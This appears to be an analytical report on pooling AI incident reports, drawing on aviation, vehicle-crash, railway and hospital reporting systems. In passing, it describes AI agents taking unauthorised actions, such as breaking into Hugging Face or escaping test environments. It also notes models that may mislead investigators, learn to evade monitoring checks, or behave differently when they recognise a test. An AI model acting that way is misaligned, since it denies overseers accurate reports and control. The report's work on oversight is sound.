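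The share of AI incidents that get reported would be even less stable than the share in aviation, because companies are still building the tools that detect misbehaviour. If a developer installs a better monitor in March and finds three times as many incidents in April, its agents may be behaving exactly as before, but a public count would make it look like the most dangerous company in the industry. Each report should therefore state how the developer discovered the incident, and developers should tell the pool when they change their monitoring. Analysts could then run the new monitor over old logs, if the developer has kept them, to see how much of the increase was real.

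## Pooling when there are few developers and few reports

Frontier AI is less likely to match the size of aviation's data pools than any of their other features. Thousands of organisations report to the European repository, while only a handful of companies train frontier models.

| Pool | Who reports | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Repository | Thousands of organisations, through about 30 national authorities | 291,458 (2019) |
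| ASRS | Individuals, and airlines that forward staff reports | Up to 126,000 (2025 estimate) |
| US crash reports on automated vehicles | 106 companies | About 9,600 (2026 estimate) |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies | No official count; roughly 30 public disclosures in four months of 2026 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed the 30 AI cases, all unauthorised actions by agents, between July and October 2026. At that pace they would disclose about 90 a year, as many reports as NASA receives in six hours.

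### What a small count can show

If developers report 4 control incidents one year and 8 the next, luck could easily explain the increase. If the underlying rate had stayed constant, each of the 12 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year. The chance of at least 8 falling in the second year would then be the same as the chance of getting at least 8 heads in 12 coin tosses. That happens in 794 of the 4,096 possible sequences of tosses, a probability of 0.19. This is a one-sided p-value, and many researchers treat a result as evidence of change only if its p-value is below 0.05.

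If the counts were 400 and 800 instead, the comparison would be with getting 800 heads in 1,200 coin tosses. The number of heads typically differs from 600 by about 17. A difference of 200 is more than eleven times as large, and practically never happens by chance.

| First-year count | Chance of at least a doubling if nothing changed | Smallest second-year count with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
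| 4 | 0.19 | 12 (a rise of 200%) |
| 40 | 0.0002 | 58 (45%) |
| 400 | Practically zero | 449 (12%) |

Improvements are equally hard to prove. If incidents fell from 4 to none, the p-value would be one in sixteen, or 0.06, so a developer that had completely fixed the problem could not yet show it from the count. Comparing companies increases the risk of a false alarm. With five developers, the chance that at least one has a rise as striking as 4 to 8 could be as high as two in three, even if nothing has changed at any of them.

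The coin-toss calculation also assumes that incidents happen independently, and AI incidents often don't. Anthropic's model filed 20 incomplete visa applications for the same reason. If an analyst counted them as 20 incidents, they would dominate a year's total. Even 400 extra reports might come from one faulty update that the developer fixed within a week. Those reports would show that something had changed, but they would be weak evidence of how safe the company's agents are in general. To assess that, analysts should count separate causes, and there will be few of them.

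### Why trends keep restarting

When yearly counts are small, analysts can add up several years of reports. This works for airliners such as the Airbus A320, which airlines have flown since 1988 and whose basic design has changed slowly. AI developers replace their models within months, so several years of reports would cover different models.

Suppose a developer's agents work 100,000 hours on one model and have 6 incidents, or 0.06 per 1,000 hours. The developer then releases an update, and the next 20,000 hours bring 2 incidents, or 0.10 per 1,000 hours, a rise of two thirds. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, the analyst would expect 1.2 incidents in 20,000 hours and would see two or more about a third of the time. By the time there are enough hours to tell whether the update is worse, the developer may have replaced the model again. Combining the two versions would give a larger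 count, but only by assuming that they fail equally often, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

A new model can also change what the rate means. The usual candidates for measuring exposure are tasks, hours of agent activity and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A new model that works faster than the old one but writes out much more of its reasoning may take fewer hours and use more tokens for the same task.

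| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 8 | 8 | None |
| Tasks | 1 million | 2 million | +100% |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 100 billion | +400% |
| Agent hours | 100,000 | 50,000 | −50% |
| Incidents per million tasks | 8 | 4 | −50% |
| Incidents per billion tokens | 0.4 | 0.08 | −80% |
| Incidents per 1,000 agent hours | 0.08 | 0.16 | +100% |

The developer could say that its agents had become five times safer per token, a critic could say that they had become twice as dangerous per hour, and both would be right. A model can look safe per token because it is wordy, or dangerous per hour because it is fast. Rates per task avoid both problems, but tasks vary widely in size.

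A better measure might be the number of actions with effects outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending an email, logging in to a website or deleting a file. An agent can do damage when it takes these actions, much as an aircraft can hit a van on a runway when it takes off or lands. Developers would first have to agree on which actions to count. Until they do, a pool should collect all four measures, because a trend that appears in all of them is less likely to come from the choice of measure.

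### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The closest existing case is the US automated vehicle industry. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers and operators of these vehicles to report crashes. Like frontier AI, the industry has a few dominant companies that change their software often.

The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, as in the robotaxis of Waymo, Google's sister company. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver has to keep watching the road. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the order applies only to the 106 companies it names. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact or during it.

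A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Companies report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly, for instance if they expect more than $1,000 of damage.

The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, and counts even if the company has not verified it. The weakness is that a company may not hear about a crash. Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to NHTSA, cited two fatal crashes involving Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from NTSB investigators after a month. Ford was already collecting data from its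 vehicles to evaluate the system, but had not designed those programmes to send crash data.

Consumer Reports wants to require any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to find and report incidents. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that it already covers information from any source. But a company that chooses not to look still has nothing to report until somebody tells it. This gap would matter more for AI agents, because a crash at least leaves damaged vehicles and usually witnesses.

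### What the 2025 amendment cut

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It reduced the paperwork and extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency often did not begin its follow-up for several days, so the one-day rule kept companies' staff on call at weekends for little benefit. The amendment also ended the requirement to report minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one, and for several companies to file duplicate reports when they had the same information about a crash.

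NHTSA expects the yearly work to fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Its chief counsel said the changes would let manufacturers develop faster while still advancing safety, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

The agency also dropped the monthly form in which a company confirmed that it had nothing to report. This was reasonable with more than 100 companies, but regulators of frontier AI should hesitate to copy it. Five developers would file at most 60 such forms a year, each stating that the company had found no reportable incident. Without the form, a regulator that received no report could not tell whether the company had found nothing, forgotten to report or chosen not to.

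NHTSA has kept monthly rather than quarterly reporting because the technology changes quickly, including through remote software updates. It expects 9,574 reports a year: 3,704 first reports about Level 2 systems, 5,425 about automated driving systems, and 445 updates to earlier reports.

### One company's numbers

Companies with automated driving systems average 81 crashes a year each, but the number varies widely between companies. Noah Washington, a motoring journalist at Torque News, examined 825 reports on such systems. Waymo had filed 697 of them (84%), Avride 41, Zoox 32 and Tesla 18.

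In a pool like this, the total depends mostly on one company. If Waymo's crashes rose by 20% because it put more cars on the road, the total would rise by 17%. If crashes at every other company doubled, the total would rise by 16%. An analyst looking only at the total could not tell ordinary growth at one company from a serious problem at all the others.

Dividing by mileage would separate them, but the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on deployed AI systems, therefore describes the counts as valuable for monitoring but not enough alone to compare how safe the systems are. When several commenters asked NHTSA to change what it collects, the agency answered that the order is an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, was not designed to compare companies,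 and would become more burdensome if it required mileage. The agency can ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation.

An analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, shows how much work the missing data create. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers first removed hundreds of redundant records from the 2021 to 2024 reports. They then discarded about a quarter of the crashes, for reasons such as the automation being off. They judged only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police.

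Waymo accounted for 89 of these more serious crashes, Cruise for 50, Zoox for 10 and all other companies for 10. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS concluded that the data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

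Even for Waymo, outsiders have to estimate part of the mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) interpolates it from the company's announcements. Its central estimate is 116 million miles in four cities, and a range of 100 to 130 million gives between 4.8 and 6.3 crashes per million miles. These figures imply about 630 crashes, so chance alone would move the rate by only about 8% in either direction, less than the uncertainty about mileage does.

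*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which pairs measures of harm with measures of exposure, had to use an industry association's mileage figures and extrapolate them to the end of 2025. It found that reported incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, but mileage grew by a factor of 3.3, so the number of incidents almost doubled. Some of the fall in the rate may come from the June 2025 amendment, which removed certain minor crashes from the count.

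A few reports can be enough to detect a large difference. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even the lowest crash rate in that range is about twice Tesla's benchmark for human driving, one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. An error in the estimated mileage or the order's low reporting threshold might explain some of the gap, since robotaxi companies report bumps that many human drivers would not.

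### What redaction hid

NHTSA publishes the reports every month with the companies' names. Companies may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its intended operating conditions, and the description of the crash. Tesla withheld every description. Washington found the same redaction notice in all 18 of Tesla's reports, although its competitors Waymo and Zoox had published detailed accounts.

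Tesla later released the descriptions. Electrek, which counted 17, judged that the automated system had not caused most of the crashes. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the descriptions also suggested that a remote human operator was driving in at least two of them. In one, the car's safety monitor asked for help, and the operator drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence. Washington had found all 18 of Tesla's reports marked "Verified Engaged", meaning that the automated system was in control at the moment of contact. If those reports included the remotely driven crashes, the coded field was misleading and only the descriptions could correct it.

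The redactions kept other manufacturers, insurers and researchers from learning from the crashes, although NHTSA could always read the full descriptions and investigate. An AI developer could make a stronger case for secrecy than Tesla, because an account of how an agent escaped its test environment may help an attacker. Someone other than the developer would therefore need to decide what the pool withholds.

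### When removing names is not enough

Deleting names keeps aviation reports anonymous because there are so many companies. Each yes-or-no detail in a report at best halves the list of companies it could be about. A reader would need about nine such details to identify one of the 262 American operators that have staff reporting programmes, but only three to identify one of five AI developers. Those three might be whether the model could control a web browser, whether the company released a new model that month, and whether it also sells cloud computing.

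AI incidents also tend to be distinctive. A record of the visa case without Anthropic's name would still mention a practice copy of a government form, and a competitor who knew which developers ran such tests could guess the source. The recipient could publish only the lesson, for example that developers should check whether a test agent can reach the live version of the website it is practising on. This would hide the source better, and other companies could act on it the same day. But they would not learn that the trouble began when a page failed to load, which might have helped them recognise a related failure of their own.

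IATA pools incident reports in its Incident Data eXchange, one of several data programmes to which more than 347 airlines and ground-handling companies belong. According to IATA's *Key Takeaways* (2026), a "rule of three" protects the contributors. Such a rule normally means that the pool shows a figure only if at least three organisations contributed to it.

The minimum is three contributors because, with only two, each could subtract its own count from the total to get the other's. If two airlines together report 12 bird strikes at an airport, the one that had 7 knows the other had 5. With a third contributor, it learns only that the other two had 5 between them. IATA can apply this rule and still publish useful detail because a typical large airport has many more than three airlines. IATA lets members compare themselves with these pooled figures.

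A total pooled from three contributors gives poor confidentiality if one of them is much larger than the others. Avride could subtract its own 41 reports from the 825 crash reports and be left with 784, 89% of which were Waymo's. For this reason, national statistics offices often add a second rule and suppress a total if one contributor accounts for most of it.

An AI pool could meet the rule of three for its yearly total and perhaps a few subtotals, but it could publish almost nothing about which failures happen at which stage. Suppose five developers file 4 reports each, and an analyst sorts the 20 reports by four stages (training, testing, internal use and customer use) and five types of failure, which makes 20 categories. If the reports fell into the categories at random, on average only one would hold reports from at least three developers. The developers' own publications would weaken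 the protection even for the totals, because readers can subtract every incident that a company has already described.

NHTSA avoids the problem by naming the companies. They keep reporting because the law requires it, although the Tesla case shows how a named company may respond. An AI pool could also name companies in mandatory reports and reserve anonymity for individual employees. Because there are thousands of employees, removing names would protect them much better than it would protect their employers.

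### Lowering the threshold

The most direct way to get more reports is to require them for milder events, as GovAI recommends for near misses. If developers had ten near misses for every control incident, 4 reports would become 44, and a rise of about 45% would be enough to count as evidence, instead of 200%.

NHTSA decided not to require reports of near misses. It wrote that doing so would add to the burden on industry, and that after reading thousands of reports it had found minor "fender benders" less likely to lead to action than more serious crashes. Similarly, IIHS researchers had to discard most of the low-threshold reports before they could make comparisons.

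The burden would be much lighter for frontier AI. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours, so 100 near misses at each of five developers would take 1,000 hours a year. Even if an AI report took ten times as long, that would be the work of about five full-time employees across companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. NHTSA's point about usefulness is stronger, but its staff already know what a serious crash looks like and can ignore scraped bumpers. Nobody yet knows which minor AI failures lead to serious ones, so reports of minor failures are more worth collecting, at least until analysts have enough of them to tell which kinds they can drop.

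### Counting events automatically

Counts of near misses depend on people's willingness to report them, but airlines also pool event counts that don't require anyone to file a report. In IATA's Flight Data eXchange, airlines contribute raw flight recordings, and IATA checks all of them against one pre-defined set of events. Because the definitions are the same for every airline, each can compare itself with operators of similar aircraft.

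Developers could run a shared set of checks over their agents' logs in the same way. Suppose five developers' agents work a combined 5 million hours a month and trigger one of the checks once every 10,000 hours. That would give 500 events a month, enough to detect a rise of about 11% from one month to the next. The developers could send only the totals, which reveal much less than a description of an escape.

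The checks would have to be accurate, though. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one task out of every 100,000, and a monitoring program catches every case but also raises a false alarm in one task out of 10,000. In a million tasks it would raise about 110 alarms, and 100 of them would be false. A rising count would probably mean that the program was raising more false alarms. Checks of flight-recorder data seldom have this problem with speed, because they compare a measured number with a fixed limit. The shared checks should therefore start with events that can be identified from a log without interpretation, such as an agent requesting a blocked website or trying to use a password it was never given.

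Developers might also train their models until the checks stopped triggering, and the models might learn to avoid the checks while still misbehaving in other ways.

### Adding more reporters

A pool could also take reports from the businesses that deploy AI models, their customers and developers' own staff. Wei and Heim describe how this works for collisions between aircraft and wildlife. A study estimated that 91% of these collisions reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% from other sources.

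NHTSA, however, found that duplicate reports were of little use to investigators and sometimes caused confusion. It used to require every company connected with a crash to report it, but now requires a second report only if the second company knows something materially different. The same rule makes sense for AI, because a hospital that uses a model knows what happened to its patients, while the developer knows what the model was doing.

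Matias and Zhang, who want reports from the whole supply chain, suggest infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST, that would take reports from companies, researchers and the public and cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Contributors that agreed to share redacted versions of their reports with other contributors would get fuller access to the hub's data. This is a clever incentive for a small deployer, but a weaker one for a large developer, which already sees more incidents than anyone else.

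Companies already hold a great deal of relevant material, such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which McGregor (2026) calls "incident analogues" in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. He founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to contribute, but writes that after eight years they largely have not, mainly because a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. He advises governments to start with security incidents, which companies are already used to sharing. A pool could begin by accepting bug reports in the form companies already keep them, without asking them to label the reports as incidents.

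More reporters would provide more facts and make individual reporters harder to identify, but the number of developers would stay the same. If 300 hospitals report the same mistake by the same model, an analyst learns how far the mistake has spread and how much harm it has done, but has still seen only one fault in one model.

### Studying cases in depth

A pool that is too small for statistics such as incident rates can still be useful as a collection of cases. A single incident proves that a failure is possible, and a second one with the same cause at another company proves that the problem is not unique to the first developer.

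NHTSA uses its much larger pool largely in this way. It reviews crash reports one by one, picks those that deserve an investigation and asks the company for more information. It says that reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. NHTSA does not rely on its thousands of reports a year to measure rates, so a regulator that receives 20 a year has little reason to try.

There is some evidence that a single well-described case helps other AI developers. According to Matias and Zhang, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents at other companies that nobody had discovered or disclosed. They could do this from a description of what to search for, without needing a trend.

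According to GovAI, the voluntary investigations of these incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. It wants independent investigations and a more reliable way to establish which agent took which action. Investigators will also face a difficulty that aviation does not have, because AI models may mislead them. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for doing this, to testers as well as investigators, and that there is no reliable method yet for minimising it. They add that there are no standards for analysing AI incidents. Investigators should therefore rely on logs of what an agent did and be suspicious of the agent's own explanation.

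A developer that has kept the model, its instructions and a copy of the test environment can rerun an incident as often as it likes, whereas aviation investigators cannot repeat a flight a thousand times to see how often it goes wrong. Suppose the developer replays the visa task 1,000 times with the practice form broken, and the agent goes to the real website in 12 runs. After an update, it does so in 30 of 1,000 runs. If the update had made no difference, a rise that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The developer can therefore get a measurement from one reported incident that the pool itself could not have produced in years.

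The replay measures how often the agent goes astray after a form has failed. Developers would still need their logs to find out how often forms fail in real use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the replay as a test. The replay works only if the developer saved everything needed for it in time, so for a small pool, rules on what to preserve after an incident matter at least as much as the deadline for reporting it.

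## Whether pooled reporting has improved safety

The case for copying aviation's reporting systems depends on whether they have made flying safer. This is hard to show because accidents are rare, and regulators, airlines and manufacturers change many things at once. The best evidence comes from an official evaluation in Europe, the failure before the Washington collision, and the experience of railways and hospitals that borrowed the aviation model.

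### Before and after the European regulation

In its 2021 evaluation, the European Commission tried to establish whether the 2014 regulation had reduced accidents and deaths. Its consultants forecast how many accidents and reports there would have been without the regulation, and treated the difference between the forecast and the actual number as the regulation's effect. This method is called interrupted time series analysis. They also ran a survey, which 99 people answered at least in part, and held 39 interviews and three workshops.

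Reports rose well above the forecast, and the accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights to 1.3. At an illustrative eight million flights a year, European airlines would have gone from 28 accidents a year to about 10. A fall that large would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times.

The main alternative explanation is other changes in the same period, not luck. The method assumes that nothing else changed when the regulation took effect, but the Commission itself credits other safety measures from the same years. The accident rate had also been falling since 2014, although the regulation did not apply until November 2015. Some companies may have prepared early, but that can hardly explain a whole year's improvement. Every member state adopted the rules on the same day, so there was no group of similar countries without the rules for comparison.

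The evaluation also raises doubts about whether the regulation made reports more useful for preventing accidents. A report helps only if somebody studies it and fixes the problem, and the Commission saw no improvement in how authorities and companies analysed and followed up occurrences. It blamed a lack of resources. Most companies already analysed their reports because other EU rules required them to run a safety management system, a set of routines for finding and dealing with hazards. The Commission therefore could not tell whether their fixes resulted from the 2014 regulation or the older rules. Ground-handling firms were an exception, as some had to start analysing reports for the first time.

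The Commission wrote that "no firm conclusions can be drawn" on whether the regulation had reduced accidents, but also that it had contributed "to some extent" to their fall. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the evidence supports the first better than the second. A stronger test would be whether accidents fell most in the countries where reporting rose most. Even that would be difficult, because a small country can go for years without an airline accident.

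### Costs and benefits

The Commission estimated that the regulation cost European aviation about €15.3 million in 2018, up from about €7.3 million in 2015. It valued the benefits from 2015 to 2019 at €66.48 million and calculated a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.14, which implies costs of about €58 million and a surplus of about €8 million. The Commission described this as "considerably more benefits than costs", which is generous for a margin of 14%. The surplus would disappear if the benefits were an eighth smaller than estimated.

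The costs are uncertain too, because few companies answered the questionnaire about them. It is also unclear whether the €15.3 million includes the €7.7 million a year that national authorities spent. If costs rose steadily between 2015 and 2018 and then levelled off, they would total about €60 million over the five years, close to the implied €58 million. The ratio therefore makes sense only if the total already includes the authorities' spending. Adding €7.7 million a year would lower the ratio to about 0.7, meaning the regulation's costs would have exceeded its benefits.

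The benefits are even harder to estimate. Valuing the accidents avoided requires an estimate of how many would have happened without the regulation, which the Commission called "almost impossible to model". The 1.14 figure is best read as a sign that costs and benefits are similar in size under the consultants' assumptions.

A break-even calculation may be more useful. If a government values preventing one death at €3 million, a crash that killed 100 people would cost €300 million in lives alone. The regulation costs about €12 million a year, so it would pay for itself by preventing one such crash every 25 years. No study of four years of accident data could detect an effect that small, so the Commission's failure to find proof is weak evidence against reporting. This is a good reason to look at individual cases, where we can trace how a report led to a repair.

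### What the databases held before the Washington collision

That path failed in the case of the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan airport. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes what each reporting system held about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters there.

| System | Who files | Period | Close calls near the airport | Per year | Who could search it |
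|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines' safety action programmes | Pilots, voluntarily | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 | 17.9 | Airlines and ASIAS, the FAA's data-sharing programme |
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Controllers | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 | 8.2 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Controllers' safety action programme | Controllers, voluntarily | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 | 26 | 2.1 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Near Midair Collision System | Pilots and controllers | Jan 1987 to Mar 2021 | 30, few of them clearly involving helicopters | 0.9 | Public, but not updated after 2021 |
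| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 0.9 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | Army staff, voluntarily | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 | Army only |

The reports were few but specific. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, an airline pilot told ASRS that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below his aircraft as he came in to land. Air traffic control had not warned him. He suggested more separation between landing aircraft and helicopters flying along the river.

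Together, the systems received about 30 such reports a year, and some described the same event. Radar data showed that helicopters on the two river routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane about 67 times a year, so even if every report described a different one of these encounters, pilots and controllers left more than half unreported. Some pilots did not report these encounters because they never knew how close the other aircraft was. Others could see it and were keeping clear by eye, as the rules allowed, so they thought there was nothing to report.

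The best-known figure from the investigation, 15,214 close encounters in just over three years, also came from radar, according to the NTSB's final report. In March 2025 the board's chair had attributed it to a voluntary reporting system, FlightGlobal reported, and this made it sound as though thousands of pilots had filed warnings. Such encounters happened on 1.6% of the airport's airline flights, nearly always during arrival. In the 85 most serious cases, the two aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

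The federal government had radar data showing how often and where aircraft came close, and reports that helped to explain why, but nobody combined the two until after 67 people had died.

### Why nobody acted

Hardly anyone could see all the evidence. PSA, the airline whose jet crashed, reviewed the pooled ASIAS figures every month, but they arrived three to six months late and did not include the radar measurements. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data. Its rules called for a programme to monitor flight data from its helicopters, but the Army said the Defense Department had declined to fund one. The pilots' and controllers' unions helped review individual reports, but neither had identified a raised risk of collision.

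Confidentiality made this worse because the most informative reports, from airline pilots, belonged to a protected programme, and even the NTSB received only summaries without identifying details. A 2012 agreement lets the NTSB request ASIAS data only about specific airline accidents and only with the approval of the programme's board.

One common safety measure was also misleading. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision looks likely, tells them to climb or descend. These instructions would be a nuisance near the ground, so the system does not give them below 900 feet during a descent. The aircraft collided well below that height. Counts of the instructions therefore left out the most dangerous part of the approach, and on this measure the airport looked better than average, with 13.9 per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally. The system still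 gave milder traffic warnings at lower altitudes. PSA required its pilots to report every instruction to climb or descend but not these warnings, and about half the airliners using the airport were not set up to record the warnings for later analysis.

The FAA had a tool that used radar to flag risky encounters automatically. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it flagged 874 encounters around the airport. Reviewers at the FAA's air traffic organisation examined each one individually, mainly to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision. They did not normally look up the voluntary reports. In 2022 the FAA introduced a procedure for reviewing groups of encounters for shared causes, but suspended it after three months to revise it and had not restored it nationwide by the time the NTSB finished its report.

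According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an account of the board's final meeting, Price said that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad" and that staff feared retaliation. The law protects aviation reporting, but it does not stop managers from making clear that reports are unwelcome.

After a near miss between an airliner and a military helicopter in 2013, staff at the airport's control tower formed a working group. They used safety reports to identify danger spots, including the place where an airliner and a military helicopter later collided, and proposed changes to the helicopter chart. Reporting worked as intended in this case, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted the changes and did not move the route. The NTSB included the failure to act on such recommendations in the probable cause of the accident.

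Helicopter operators were also largely unaware that their aircraft kept setting off airliners' collision warnings, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The FAA requires airlines to notify others who could address a hazard, but, as Price pointed out, its guidance for its own air traffic organisation contains no such requirement.

Anyone could have found the underlying danger without a database by drawing the helicopter and aeroplane paths on one diagram. A helicopter flying over the river's eastern shore at the permitted 200 feet would have had only about 75 feet between it and an aeroplane descending to the shorter runway. FAA rules require a yearly review of each helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce records of any such review for Washington.

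This failure drew attention because it ended in a collision, so it does not show how often pooled data fails. Elsewhere, an analyst may have spotted a similar pattern and moved a route, preventing a crash without any public hearing to record it. However, the FAA's later actions suggest that its data had been good enough to reveal the danger. By mid-March 2025 it had removed the dangerous section of the route, and it used the same kinds of data to look for conflicts on helicopter routes at other airports.

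The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them with their locations. This would resemble EASA's use of aircraft broadcasts to measure satellite jamming. It would not reveal anything pilots reported in confidence, and it would not depend on anyone's willingness to write a report.

### The railway copy

US railways have copied the aviation model closely. Their Confidential Close Call Reporting System began as a pilot in 2007 and became a full programme in 2014 (Federal Railroad Administration, 2026). NASA handles the reports much as it handles those sent to ASRS.

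The railways added a step that ASRS lacks. At each participating railway, a peer review team of workers, managers and federal inspectors reads the reports, repeatedly asks why something happened to find the causes, and proposes a fix. If the fix needs money or another department's help, the team passes it to more senior staff. The railways also dropped an important feature of ASRS, that anyone in aviation can report to it. Railway workers are covered only if their employer has joined, under an agreement with the unions and the regulator.

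Evaluators of the early pilot sites found fewer derailments at three sites, fewer injuries at one and fewer disciplinary hearings at two. In one case, the review team studied reports of trains running through switches set for another track and worked on ways to prevent this. By the midpoint of the pilot, the rate of derailments from this cause had halved. This is better evidence than Europe's accident rate, because the team worked on one hazard and accidents from that hazard became less frequent. However, the results come from a few sites over a few years, and the sites could have improved for other reasons.

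The larger programme has not repeated that finding. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) evaluated it for the Department of Transportation, which includes the railway regulator. Their report, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, compared accidents per million train miles at railways inside and outside the programme. Members sometimes had lower rates, but not consistently from year to year, and the comparison could not account for other safety measures. Railways that volunteered may also have been safer to begin with.

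The main obstacle was a lack of records. To show that a report prevented accidents, a railway has to record the report, the repair and the accidents that followed. Only one railway in the study, New York's Metro-North, did this formally. The others relied on informal methods such as asking workers whether a change had helped.

Multer and colleagues also sorted 232 repairs by type:

| Type of repair | Number | Share |
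|---|---|---|
| Administrative, such as a memo or a changed procedure | 101 | 43.5% |
| Symbolic, such as a sign or marking | 63 | 27.2% |
| Engineering, such as modified equipment | 36 | 15.5% |
| Behavioural | 32 | 13.8% |

About one in five fixes was a written communication such as a memo, the most common type. Memos are quick and cheap, and a review team can often issue one without anyone else's approval. But they work only if people read and remember them, whereas a redesigned switch protects even a tired crew. If most reports end in a memo, the reports may do little to reduce accidents.

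Protecting reporters' identities also slowed the programme. NASA holds every report for at least 30 days so that managers cannot easily connect it with a recent event. Processing can take up to 90 days, and the review team may not meet for some time after that. NASA now notifies railways of urgent hazards within about five days. Despite the holding period, managers at very small railways could often guess from the time of day or the type of job who had written a report.

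Other weaknesses came from the agreements that protect staff. Some workers reported an event they thought was covered, learned that it was not, and then faced discipline. Their colleagues then reported less or left out details. The agreements also had to change with technology. When railways installed automatic train control, it detected speeding that managers would previously have known about only if the driver reported it, so the parties had to decide again what the programme covered.

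The programme was also fragile. Reports fell by 64% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic cut train services and many experienced staff left. By May 2024 reporting was still below its 2018 peak, although more railways had joined.

Metro-North avoided several of these problems by hiring a manager whose main task is to run the programme, arrange confidential interviews when a report lacks detail, and keep a dashboard that any employee can consult. According to the manager, who is not a neutral judge, one-sentence reports have turned into full risk analyses as a result. The evaluators treat the railway as an example of good practice, but they do not claim that the programme has reduced accidents.

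### What hospitals copied

Hospitals are a harder test of the model because patients are harmed far more often than airline passengers. In 2000 the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, agreed with NASA to build a Patient Safety Reporting System modeled on ASRS. Hospital staff could send NASA confidential reports, and NASA removed the names.

NASA's scheme had a neutral recipient for reports, as ASRS does, but the department could not offer an equivalent of the FAA's waiver. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence because it issues the licence, whereas the states license American nurses and doctors. The department also already ran an internal system in which hospital teams investigated the causes of an event and managers had to respond. NASA's scheme therefore offered staff less protection than ASRS offers pilots, and it competed with a channel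 that could get problems fixed. NASA ran the scheme for some years but no longer does, and there is little public evidence of what it changed.

From 2003 the National Health Service (NHS) in England pooled incident reports from hospitals and other services in the National Reporting and Learning System, which came to receive more than a million a year. The system copied aviation's central database and shared categories, but not the expert attention that makes a report useful. National reviewers concentrated on reports of death and severe harm, so most near-miss reports were added to the statistics without a specialist reading them. Until 2017 England also had no healthcare equivalent of the independent bodies that investigate air accidents.

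Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in aviation and healthcare, argued in 2016 that health services had come to value the number of reports above their quality and had neglected investigation. He thought they should seek fewer reports, limited to serious or surprising incidents.

Even a million reports covered only a small part of what went wrong. A 2007 study by Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues compared one large English hospital's reporting system with its patients' notes. Across about 1,000 admissions, staff had reported roughly one in six of the incidents found in either source. The reporting system had picked up six of the 110 admissions in which a patient was harmed. The researchers could measure the gap only because the hospital kept notes on every patient, whether or not anyone filed a report.

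The NHS began replacing the database with the Learn from Patient Safety Events service in 2021. The new service's better form and software will help staff to report, but will not provide the people needed to read a million reports or the authority to change how a hospital works. American railways had far fewer reports and a team at each company to read them, but still struggled to do more than send memos in response.
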